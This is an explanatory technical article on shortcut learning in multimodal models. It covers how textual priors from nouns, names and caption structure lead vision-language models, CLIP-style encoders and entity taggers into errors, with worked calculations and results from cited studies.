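# Shortcut learning in multimodal models: how nouns and other textual priors mislead entity recognition

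## What shortcuts, textual priors and entity recognition are

A multimodal model takes in text and images together. One of its common jobs is entity recognition, which means identifying the people, places, organisations or objects that a text mentions or a picture shows, and classifying each by type. Captions and questions usually agree with the pictures beside them, so a model can learn to do much of this job from the words alone. It then makes mistakes when the words and picture disagree. *Beyond Unimodal Shortcuts* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from social media, in which a post names "Iggy" but the photograph beside it shows the basketball player Kevin Durant. The model has to list the names in the post and draw a box around each named person who is visible. It draws Iggy's box around Durant, even though it correctly recognises Durant when given the photograph without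 the text. The right output for Iggy was "None", because Iggy is a text-only entity, named in the text but not shown in the image.

### Shortcuts, priors and other causes of error

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Many rules fit the training data, but only some of them also work on new examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set contains. Of the rules that pass this test, only some keep working when the data change systematically. These should include the one the designers intended, and the rules that fail at this stage are shortcuts.

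Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended cue. The same problem occurs with photographs, where a model trained mostly on cows on grass can fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

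A comparable rule for posts with pictures would be "if the text names a person and the photograph shows one, they are the same person". This rule is probably right for most posts. It would produce the Iggy error, though one error cannot prove that a model follows the rule.

Such a rule is based on a textual prior, which is what a model expects from the words alone, before it takes the image into account. Much of this expectation comes from nouns, both common nouns ("chair") and proper names ("Jordan"). A prior can also be useful. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text only, then added image input and compared the results in more than 100 controlled experiments. What the models had learned from text, especially from code, mathematics and academic writing, carried over to reasoning about images.

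The expectation causes harm when it overrides the evidence in the model's input. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, show models a picture of a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and ask what he wrote. Most mainstream models reply 114, which is the correct sum but not what he wrote. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, distinguish the prior answer, which a learned regularity favours, from the grounded answer, which the image supports. For an ordinary peacock, both are "2 legs". An observer can tell which one the model gave only when the two differ, as they do for a peacock edited to have three legs.

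Even then, a wrong answer has other possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may be unable to make out the picture. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, rule these out one at a time before they blame a prior. Take an image of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword:

1. With a normal picture of the statue, does the model know that it holds a torch?
2. In the altered picture, can it recognise the statue at all?
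3. If a sentence of text also states that the statue holds a sword, will the model accept it? (Some models resist any claim that contradicts common sense, whatever the medium.)
4. With the altered picture alone, does it accept the sword?

A model counts as relying on a language prior only if it passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. By this standard, the Iggy example is good but incomplete evidence. The image-only run shows that the model could recognise Durant from the image, but not that it could recognise Iggy. If it couldn't, it might have been guessing.

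Wang and colleagues distinguish poor perception from a prior that overrides what the model sees by showing the model solved examples first. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of a large model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that contradict the prior, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Since the examples do not change the model's weights, the model could presumably already read those pictures. Leg counting complicates this interpretation because accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 6 points in that task.

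Following the text need not mean neglecting the image, either. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave models a passage and a picture that supported different answers. They describe a model's preference for the passage's answer, in log-odds, as

preference = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Here π₀ is the model's preference before it receives the text or the image. e_T and e_V are the strength of the evidence in the text and in the image, positive if it favours the text's answer and negative if it favours the image's. The two β values are the weights the model gives each source. Suppose e_T = 3, e_V = −2, β_T = 0.8, β_V = 1.1 and π₀ = 0. The sum is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2, so the model follows the text even though it weights the image more heavily. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in preferences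 for three of the four models tested and 69% for the fourth. Barua and colleagues conclude that much of the "blind faith in text" in earlier reports comes from strong textual evidence. That explanation is weaker for a question such as "Is there a chair in the image?", because its noun, unlike a passage, asserts nothing about the scene.

Models can also make the opposite error. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from general knowledge when they were shown a picture that contradicted it. Their accuracy fell from 86 to 96% without the conflict to 17.7 to 55.7% with it, because they reported what the picture showed.

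### The tasks

The oldest form of named entity recognition needs only text. Given "Jordan flew to Chicago", a system should mark "Jordan" as a person and "Chicago" as a location. *Multimodal Named Entity Recognition for Short Social Media Posts* (Moon, Neves and Carvalho, 2018) added images. The system still labels names in the text, but the image supplies context that a caption of five or six words lacks. In "monopoly is da best", the first word could be an economics term or a board game, and a photograph of the board shows that it means the game.

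Grounded multimodal named entity recognition also locates named entities in the image. For each name, the system outputs a triple of the name, its type, and either the corner coordinates of a box or "None". Ma, Zhang and colleagues use the example of a post that mentions Spurs and the Premier League beside a picture of a cake box with the football club's logo. The correct triples are (Spurs, organisation, a box around the logo) and (Premier League, organisation, None). The usual dataset, Twitter-GMNER, has 10,000 posts with images and uses four entity types: person, organisation, location and other.

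Entity linking goes beyond identifying an entity's type and matches the mention to an entry in a knowledge base. "Jordan" might mean the basketball player or the country, and a photograph of the ruins at Petra would make the country more likely.

Yes/no questions about objects test common nouns. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known set, POPE, which contains questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present. The other half concern absent objects, chosen at random, by how frequent they are in the whole dataset, or by how often they appear with something in the picture. The third method might produce a question about a chair when the image contains a dining table but no chair. POPE remains in use; *Beyond Logits* (2026) runs a version with over 20,000 question-answer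 pairs.

The last task is to name the entity in a picture. For example, a user gives the model a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asks "What is this building?" The text contains no candidate name, though a question like "Which church is this?" can still suggest a wrong category.

What counts as a shortcut depends on the role of words in each of these tasks. The text of a post is the only proper source for the list of names in it, and often the best source for their types. For the box or the chair, the noun only specifies what to look for, so a model that treats the noun as evidence that the thing is there is taking a shortcut.

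### Three kinds of model, and where text enters each

The early systems for posts with pictures are taggers that combine text and image features. Moon and colleagues' tagger moves through a caption word by word. At each step it uses one vector for the word, one for its spelling, and one for the whole picture, which stays the same throughout. A small attention module takes a weighted average of the three vectors, and a sequence model turns the averages into labels. Text therefore supplies two of the three inputs as well as the order of the words. With four entity types, adding images raised the F1 score (explained below) only from 50.5 to 52.4. When the task was to find the names without typing them, F1 fell from 68.9 to 68.0. Training therefore does little to make such a tagger use the image.

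Contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, use separate encoders to turn images and text into vectors. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user writes candidate captions ("a photo of a chair", "a photo of a dog") and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Text can affect the result through these captions and through words printed in the picture, because the image encoder responds to them.

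Multimodal language models, also called VLMs, MLLMs or LVLMs, answer in free text. Li and colleagues describe them as a vision encoder, a language model and a network connecting the two. Developers first train the vision encoder and the language model separately, then align them on captioned images, then tune the whole model on instructions about pictures. Han and colleagues use a contrastive model as the vision encoder, and their connecting network turns each picture into 576 vectors that the language model processes much like words. Text enters these models in more places than in the other two families: through the prompt, the words of the answer so far, and everything the language model learned before it was given images. Grounded recognition used to need separate components in sequence, one to find the names and another to find the boxes. *E2E-GMNER* (2026) does the whole task inside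 one multimodal language model, which avoids passing errors from one component to the next but exposes both the names and the boxes to the same textual prior.

### How the scores work

Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of posts contains 10 correct triples and a model outputs 8, of which 6 are right. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. In the grounded task, a triple is correct only if its name, type and location are all correct, so the Iggy triple is counted as wrong even though "Iggy" appears in the post and names a person.

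A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Researchers measure this overlap as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. If they are offset by 40 pixels, they share 6,000 and cover 14,000, which gives 0.43. Ma, Zhang and colleagues accept a box at 0.5 or more, while *Multi-Grained Query-Guided Set Prediction Network for Grounded Multimodal Named Entity Recognition* (2024) requires more than 0.5. If the true location is "None", only a prediction of "None" is correct.

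A model can get a respectable F1 without using the image at all. On POPE's random questions, MultiModal-GPT had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which is what a system gets by answering "yes" every time. Its F1 was 66.7, the same as that of the fairly competent model in the example above, but its accuracy of 50% revealed the problem.

### The early history

Researchers first measured the problem at scale in visual question answering, where a model answers free-form questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that in the main dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, partly because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the picture and tended to ask about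 things in it. Goyal and colleagues therefore collected, for most questions, a second, similar image with a different answer. When trained on the old data, the best model they tested fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on the rebalanced dataset, VQA v2.0, which came into use in 2017, and a model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that "2" was still the answer to 27% of "how many" questions in the new training data. Another dataset, VQA-CP, is harder because its training and test questions have different answer frequencies, so "2" might be the most common answer in one and "1" in the other. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction*, report that a stronger model, LXMERT, scored 73.1% on VQA v2.0 but 51.8% on VQA-CP. Newer benchmarks have the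 same problem. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, withheld the video from models taking video-understanding tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 58.2% of the questions in VideoMME correctly, where guessing would get 25%. The designers of VideoMME had tried to filter out such questions using the best model available at the time.

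## Why training on captioned images favours nouns

Training lowers a model's average error, so a model learns to use the image only as far as doing so reduces that error. In the older question-answering datasets, a model could predict many of the answers from the words alone, which left little error for the image to remove. Information theory provides a way to measure this amount.

### How much the image can add

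Let Y be the label, T the text and V the image. The entropy H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains after an ideal predictor has read the text. H(Y|T,V) is what remains after it has seen the image as well. The image contributes the difference:

I(Y;V|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,V) ≤ H(Y|T)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty cannot fall below zero. Suppose the question is whether there is a chair in the picture, and a predictor that reads only the text is right 95% of the time. The uncertainty left for the image is then at most

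−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits per item

If "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, the label carries 1 bit of information, so the text supplies at least 0.71 bits. For the old questions beginning "Do you see a", "yes" was right 87% of the time, so by the same calculation the image can supply at most 0.56 bits.

Individual items vary widely around this average. If the text favours one answer with 95% confidence, the image can save only 0.07 bits when that answer is right, but 4.3 bits when it is wrong. The image therefore helps most on conflict items, where text and image point to different answers, but these are rare in training data.

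A small possible gain from using the image does not prove that a model will ignore it, since a large enough model might still learn to gain the last 0.29 bits. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about robots that ignore the text instead of the image. In its data, many video frames share a single instruction, and a visible drawer nearly always comes with an instruction to open or close it. A robot that ignores its instructions therefore does almost as well in training as one that follows them. Xu and colleagues conclude that training ends with the simpler, vision-only robot. Their inequality shows only that ignoring the instruction does little harm to training performance. Their conclusion also assumes that training finds the simpler rule first, which is plausible but depends on the model.

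### Why matching nouns is almost enough

Contrastive models such as CLIP cannot ignore the image, because their whole training consists of matching images to captions. They can, however, ignore most of the caption. Consider a training batch of four pictures with these captions:

- a dog on a beach
- a chair in a kitchen
- a horse in a field
- a boat on a lake

The training step works as follows:

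1. One encoder turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each caption.
2. The program computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, which gives 16 numbers.
3. It divides each similarity by a small number called the temperature, which magnifies the differences, and takes the exponential.
4. For each picture, it divides the result for the right caption by the sum of the results for all four. This is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption.
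5. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the batch. The program then repeats the calculation from captions to pictures.

An untrained model gives each of the four captions a probability of about 1/4, so its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If a model recognises only nouns, its similarity is 1 when the nouns match the picture and 0 when they do not. With a temperature of 0.07, the right caption gets a weight of exp(1/0.07), about 1.6 million, and the three wrong ones get exp(0) = 1 each. The loss is then about 0.000002, so learning verbs or word order could hardly reduce it further.

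The result changes if the batch contains two pictures captioned "a girl sits on the grass" and "a girl lies on the grass". The noun-only model gives both captions a similarity of 1 to both pictures, so it assigns each caption a probability of 1/2. The loss on each picture is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the model can remove it only by learning the verbs.

Captions that share all their nouns rarely appear in the same random batch. If two random captions share all their nouns with probability p, a model that uses only nouns has an average loss of roughly (N − 1) × p × ln 2 in a batch of N. For a batch of 1,000 and a p of one in a million, this is 0.0007. One remedy is to deliberately add near-identical captions, called hard negatives, to the batch.

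Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) reached the same diagnosis through experiments in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. Large caption datasets cover many subjects but contain few images whose captions use similar words, so a model can do well without learning word order. To check this, they shuffled the words of every caption in COCO, a standard set of photographs with hand-written captions, and had models pick the right caption for each picture. BLIP, a model trained partly with a contrastive loss, ranked a correct caption first for 81.4% of pictures with normal captions and 69.0% with shuffled ones. CLIP fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. The paper calls such losses marginal, which is fair for BLIP but not for CLIP, whose score fell by about a third. Some of that loss may have occurred because scrambled text is unusual, but both models kept most of their accuracy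 without any usable word order.

### An artificial shortcut

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested what the contrastive loss does when an easy cue is available. They laid images of handwritten digits over the top of each training picture and added the same number to the end of its captions. A caption about a baseball player at bat, for example, ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". Each picture had its own number, unrelated to its content. They then used these data to fine-tune CLIP and to train a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

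Both models matched pictures to captions perfectly when the test pictures and captions contained digits. The table shows their scores on the test without digits. Each score is the sum of six retrieval percentages, so the maximum is 600.

| Model and dataset | Trained without digits | Trained with digits |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
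| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned practically nothing except the digits. CLIP was worse at matching pictures with captions after fine-tuning than before.

When Bleeker and colleagues put the digits only on the pictures or only in the captions, where they could not help with matching, CLIP's scores did not fall and those of VSE++ fell only slightly, so the digits did not simply interfere with matching. They also varied how many different numbers were used. The more numbers there were, the better each one identified its picture, and the more the models' scores fell when the digits were removed.

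Nouns are a less reliable cue than these numbers, and they describe something real in the picture. The experiment therefore shows that a contrastive loss allows an easy cue to crowd out everything else, but not how much nouns do this in ordinary training. Captions that repeat text printed in the image are a closer natural equivalent to the numbers. The two remedies that Bleeker and colleagues tried recovered only part of the lost performance.

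### Do trained models know nouns better than verbs?

The main tests of this bias towards nouns date from 2021 to 2024. Their scores are outdated because the models tested were much smaller and older than today's, but the test designs are still useful.

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, a test named after subject, verb and object. It has 421 verbs and more than 48,000 pairs of images and sentences. Each sentence comes with a matching picture and at least one foil, which differs in a single element. For a girl lying on grass, the foil might show a puppy lying on grass (wrong subject), a girl sitting on grass (wrong verb) or a girl lying on a beach (wrong object). Three people judged each pair, and the researchers kept it if two of them agreed. The model had to decide whether the sentence and picture matched.

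The main model, a close copy of an early system called ViLBERT, accepted 93.8% of the matching pairs. It rejected 52.4% of the object foils, 39.5% of the subject foils and 27.8% of the verb foils. Verbs remained the hardest when Hendricks and Nematzadeh grouped the items by how often their words appeared together in the training data, so rarity does not explain the result.

The model was not good at nouns either. On an older test called FOIL, which replaces one noun in a caption (such as "dog" with "cat"), it accepted 99.0% of the correct captions but rejected only 11.8% of the wrong ones. Hendricks and Nematzadeh suspected the training data, which used web captions that often mention things not in the picture. A model trained on them may learn that a loosely related caption counts as a match. This would also encourage the mistake with text-only entities, where a model treats a name in a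 post as a description of whoever is in the photograph.

To test this, they trained the same model on COCO, whose captions are cleaner. It rejected 55.5% of the verb foils, twice as many as before, and 73.4% of the object foils. But part of the improvement came from rejecting pairs more often. The model accepted only 75.2% of the matching pairs, so its overall score rose only from 64.3% to 68.0%.

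CLIP does much better on the same pictures under an easier scoring rule. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) counted an item as correct if CLIP scored the matching picture higher than the foil by any margin. CLIP was right on 88.8% of object foils, 86.9% of subject foils and 81.5% of verb foils, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still higher for nouns, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points.

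In *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024) argue that matching tests underestimate what models know about verbs. In a matching test, a model judges whether a whole sentence fits an image, and it can judge correctly for the wrong reason. One of their models correctly rejected "The person ran on the trail" for a picture of someone walking, but an analysis of its attention suggested that it had relied mostly on the words "person" and "trail". They therefore hid the verb in a correct caption and asked the model to fill the gap. They counted the answer as correct if any form of the hidden verb was among the model's top five guesses.

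Four models of the ViLBERT generation found the verb in SVO-Probes captions about 74% of the time. Beňová and colleagues conclude that the models understand verbs better than earlier work suggested, but their own controls weaken this conclusion. With the whole image hidden, the same models still found the verb 60 to 63% of the time, so seeing the image added only 11 to 15 percentage points. BERT, the text-only model from which all four started, scored 36.1%. Most of the improvement over BERT therefore came from learning how captions are usually worded.

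The two studies are compatible because a model can often predict the verb from the nouns around it and still fail to detect when the picture shows a different action. The blind scores also help explain why training does so little to teach verbs, since the nouns already make many of them predictable.

Beňová and colleagues also reran the matching test. Scores on verbs were 57 to 59% if matching pairs and foils count equally, as they do in the original study. This is close to the 60.8% that Hendricks and Nematzadeh found. Beňová and colleagues got 45 to 47%, apparently worse than guessing, because they averaged over all items, and the foils outnumber the matching pairs by about two to one.

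### Word order and the purple lemon

A model that used only the nouns in a caption would also confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called ARO (attribution, relation and order). For a picture of a horse grazing, BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. On average across 48 relations, BLIP and CLIP each chose the right caption 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model scored above 52% on "to the left of" or "to the right of". Many of the other items could be solved without the image, because the wrong caption describes something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. A high score on ARO may therefore reflect a textual prior, but a low score suggests that the model barely represents word order.

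The models differed more on attributes, where they had to choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". BLIP got 88% of these right and CLIP 62%. CLIP was still somewhat sensitive to word order. Given an original COCO caption and four rearranged versions, it picked the original 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, found another consequence, that CLIP often gives an object the colour of the one beside it. They showed CLIP a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant and asked it to complete "In this picture, the color of the lemon is …" with one of five colours, and it chose purple. Across 494 pictures of paired fruit and vegetables, it gave the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. With only one object in the picture,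 it was right 92.9% of the time, so it could recognise the colours.

Yamada and colleagues call this the concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats both picture and caption as unordered bags of concepts and picks the caption that covers the most of the picture. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its usual yellow, but not for the eggplant. "Purple" evokes an eggplant, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon" does. If this is right, the bias should disappear when the objects have unusual colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant, and it did. On such pictures, CLIP chose the named object's colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7%.

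The training objective seems to affect this bias. Yamada and colleagues measure the bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means a model names the two objects' colours equally often. CLIP scored 0.96. BLIP scored 0.90 with the part trained contrastively and 0.52 with the part trained to write captions. OFA, which learned only by generating text, scored 0.11 and named the right colour 85.5% of the time. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the models also differ in their data and design.

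An attempted repair produced a different shortcut. Yamada and colleagues added a layer to CLIP that processed image and text together, then trained this layer on visual questions. The model mostly stopped calling lemons purple. But on the unusually coloured fruit, the share of right answers fell from 43.6% to 21.6%, and about 70% of the answers named a colour that neither object had. The new layer had apparently learned which colours things normally have, the kind of textual prior that makes a model call a red lemon yellow.

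### The start of the caption

Contrastive models, including newer ones, also depend heavily on the first words of a caption. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) tested the original CLIP, an open version called OpenCLIP, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 on pictures with long captions. The researchers put the sentence "This is a photo." in front of each caption up to five times, which pushed the useful words further back without adding information. All four models became worse at matching the captions to the pictures, and SigLIP and SigLIP2 got much worse after only one or two added sentences. Swapping the first two sentences of each caption instead hurt SigLIP2 the most, by 8.5%, although it is the newest of the four and better than the older ones at ordinary retrieval.

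Lavoie and colleagues trace the preference for early words to how people and language models write captions. Most training captions are a single short sentence. Longer ones usually open with a summary that names the main things in the picture, such as three giraffes at a zoo, and give the details later. The opening sentence is often enough to identify the picture, so training does little to make the model use the rest. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on long captions to fix this, still lost 9.7% when the first and fourth sentences were swapped and 17.1% when the first was missing. The preference for early words reinforces the preference for nouns, because the main nouns tend to come first.

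The position of text within a caption is part of the explanation, as well as its content. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2025) divided captions into six segments, hid all but one, and moved that one through the six positions. Every segment worked best at the beginning. Long-CLIP found the right picture 58.1% of the time when the first segment was in its usual place, but only 27.8% when it was last.

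They then trained another copy of Long-CLIP on captions with the sentences in random order, so that the summary no longer came first. The same move reduced this copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 38.2%, a drop about a third smaller than without shuffling. The remaining drop could come from the design of the text encoder or from the original CLIP training, which the shuffled version had also undergone. Design clearly has some influence, since TULIP, which encodes word positions differently, fell from 66% to 6.5% when the first segment moved back just two places.

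In tests of a contrastive model, a name at the start of a caption is therefore not equivalent to the same name at the end. A comparison between two captions should keep the noun in the same position, or it may measure the effect of position instead.

### What a multimodal language model inherits

A multimodal language model gets its textual priors by another route, because its language model has already learned to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. The later training with images usually keeps the same objective. For a caption of words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

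−Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, V)

Each word thus depends on the words before it as well as on the image V. Suppose the caption begins "A surfer rides a wave on a", and the language model already gives "surfboard" a probability of 95%. Its loss on that word is 0.05 before it uses the picture, so the picture can reduce the loss by at most 0.05. If the surfer is riding a door, to which the model gives a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9 and the picture could reduce it far more, but such photographs are very rare.

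The information bound applies here too, but multimodal language models start from a different point than contrastive models. A contrastive model has to learn from captioned images which words are useful, and it cannot lower its loss at all without using the picture. A multimodal language model can predict much of the text before it is trained on any images, so it only has to learn from them what the text does not already predict. Because its text-based rule is in place before training on images starts, the assumption missing from the argument of Xu and colleagues holds, at least for these models.

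Training a model to generate text has an advantage, because predicting a whole caption requires getting the verbs and word order right as well as the nouns. This fits OFA's good result on the lemons. A multimodal language model also normally reads text with its own language model, so it does not directly inherit the failures of CLIP's text encoder, such as its dependence on early words. But many of these models use CLIP's image encoder, as Lavoie and colleagues note. If contrastive training did little to make that encoder record who is doing what, the language model may not receive that information, and would rely on its prior instead.

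Recent models still show inherited priors, as when they corrected the boy's wrong sum in the 2026 test by Ma, Zhuang and colleagues. Caption training is unlikely to have caused this error, since few captions contain sums. The models presumably learned the arithmetic from text, and better captions alone would probably not stop them from using it instead of the picture.

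## Errors when named entities are extracted from posts with pictures

Names, like sums and common nouns, create expectations that can mislead a model even when there is no picture. In the sentence "Gonzales is a small city in Ascension Parish, Louisiana", standard taggers label "Gonzales" a person because it is usually a surname, even though the rest of the sentence shows that it is a city. This error is called name regularity bias.

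### Name regularity bias

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, built a test set for it called NRB:

1. They took names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things that share a name. The page for "Bromwich" links to a town, a football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich.
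2. They collected sentences that used the name in each linked article, and gave the name the type of the article's subject. In Kenny Bromwich's article, "Bromwich" is therefore a person.
3. They ran a popular tagger from Stanford and kept only the sentences where it chose a wrong type with a confidence above 0.85.
4. They ran a second tagger that replaced the name with a blank and worked out the type from the nearby words. For a sentence placing the Japanese city of Obama in Fukui Prefecture, it gave location 0.61, organisation 0.28 and person 0.11. They kept a sentence only if this tagger was right and its first choice led by at least 0.25.
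5. A human reader removed the faulty examples, which were 1.3% of the total.

This left 5,275 sentences in which the name suggests one type and the words around it show another. A control set of 5,192 sentences uses the same names in a way that both taggers got right, such as "Obama" for the president. The nearby words in these sentences reveal little about the type, so a model has to rely on the name. The control set matters because the models learned from news articles, and poor results on both sets could simply be due to Wikipedia's different writing style.

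The table shows F1 scores for models trained on CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text. The first three are older sequence models (LSTMs) that use word vectors from another network. Ghaddar and colleagues made the last two by fine-tuning BERT itself.

| Model | News test | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
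| BERT-base | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

A tagger that gave every name its usual type and ignored the sentence would score close to 100 on the control set and close to 0 on NRB. Flair-LSTM comes close to this pattern, yet it has the best score on the news test. BERT does much better on NRB, probably because its original training hid words and made it predict them from their surroundings. When Ghaddar and colleagues started BERT from random weights, its NRB score fell to the level of the LSTMs. Training on a news collection four times as large barely changed BERT's score, but adding noise to the names during training helped, as a later section explains.

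The NRB scores measure how a model behaves when a name and its context conflict. They cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary text, because NRB contains only sentences that one tagger had already mislabeled.

Today's language models still have some of this bias. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as the surname "Adomite", which resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short texts, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and asked 12 language models to pick out the people. The models' recall was 20 to 40% lower than for common first names. But they wrote the texts so that each name could refer to either a person or a thing. The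 results therefore show that models rely on spelling when the context is unclear, which is a weaker fault than overriding a clear context, as in NRB.

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) conclude more favourably in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* that language models do not tag names merely by recalling memorised pairs of names and labels. They tested this by replacing labels such as "person" with arbitrary symbols such as "A". The test shows that a model can work with unfamiliar labels, but it does not rule out name regularity bias. A model that associates "Gonzales" with people can still label it "A" if the instructions explain that "A" means a person. Their best fine-tuned model scored 93.9 on the CoNLL-2003 test, but Flair-LSTM's results show that a model can score highly there while relying heavily on names.

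Worked examples did little to remedy shortcut learning in an older model, BERT. In *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on five examples of each entity type. Adding worked examples to the input raised its F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 28.7 to 46.3, but even strings of random words raised it to 41.3. On NRB, the worked examples rarely helped. The paper concludes that they mainly make a model more confident in the superficial patterns it has already learned.

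### What pictures added to early taggers

A picture could in principle correct these errors, since a photograph of a main street beside "Gonzales" would suggest a town. Chen, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Can images help recognize entities?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used three datasets:

- Twitter-2015, with about 8,300 posts averaging 95 characters
- Twitter-2017, with about 7,200 posts averaging 64 characters
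- a new set of about 3,800 Snapchat posts averaging 37 characters, which they collected because text and picture are more closely related there

The taggers received image information in several ways. Concatenation joins a vector for the picture to the vector for each word. Visual attention weights regions of the picture according to the text, then passes the result through a gate that limits how much of it reaches the tagger. Co-attention also weights the words according to the picture. VisualBERT, a model trained on captioned images, processes words and detected objects together. The simplest method adds a caption of the picture, written by another model, to the post. The table shows F1 scores.

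| Model and image input | Twitter-2015 | Twitter-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 71.5 | 85.4 |
| BERT, concatenation | 71.5 | 86.4 |
| BERT, visual attention | 69.8 | 85.3 |
| BERT, co-attention | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| BERT, caption | 71.5 | 86.8 |
| VisualBERT, text only | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| VisualBERT, detected objects | 70.1 | 84.7 |
| VisualBERT, caption | 69.7 | 84.9 |

Adding pictures raised a model's score by at most 1.4 points, and visual attention lowered the score by 1.7 points on Twitter-2015. VisualBERT with pictures did worse than BERT without them. Captions added only 0.6 points on the Snapchat posts, although those posts had been chosen to make the pictures more likely to help.

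Such small gains do not prove that the taggers were taking a shortcut, because the pictures may have contained little useful information. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gains to the weak connection between names and pictures in Twitter posts. In one of their examples, a post mentions Justin Trudeau in a remark about oil and the Canadian dollar, but the picture is unrelated to him. The tagger with visual attention labelled his name "miscellaneous" instead of "person".

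Pictures also helped a lot in some cases that don't show up in the averages. On posts of seven words or fewer, the text-only tagger did much worse than those with pictures. On names that had more than one possible type in Twitter-2015, it scored 63.3, compared with 68.9 for captions and 71.6 for visual attention. Visual attention had the worst overall result on that dataset among the BERT taggers, but it was the best on these names, for which a picture should matter most. However, detected objects lowered VisualBERT's score on the same names from 63.9 to 61.9.

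Pictures helped less with unfamiliar names. On Twitter-2015, concatenation raised the score from 84.7 to 87.2 for names that had appeared in training with the same type. For other names, no method did noticeably better than the text-only score of 65.4. But on Twitter-2017, captions raised the score for these other names from 76.5 to 79.4.

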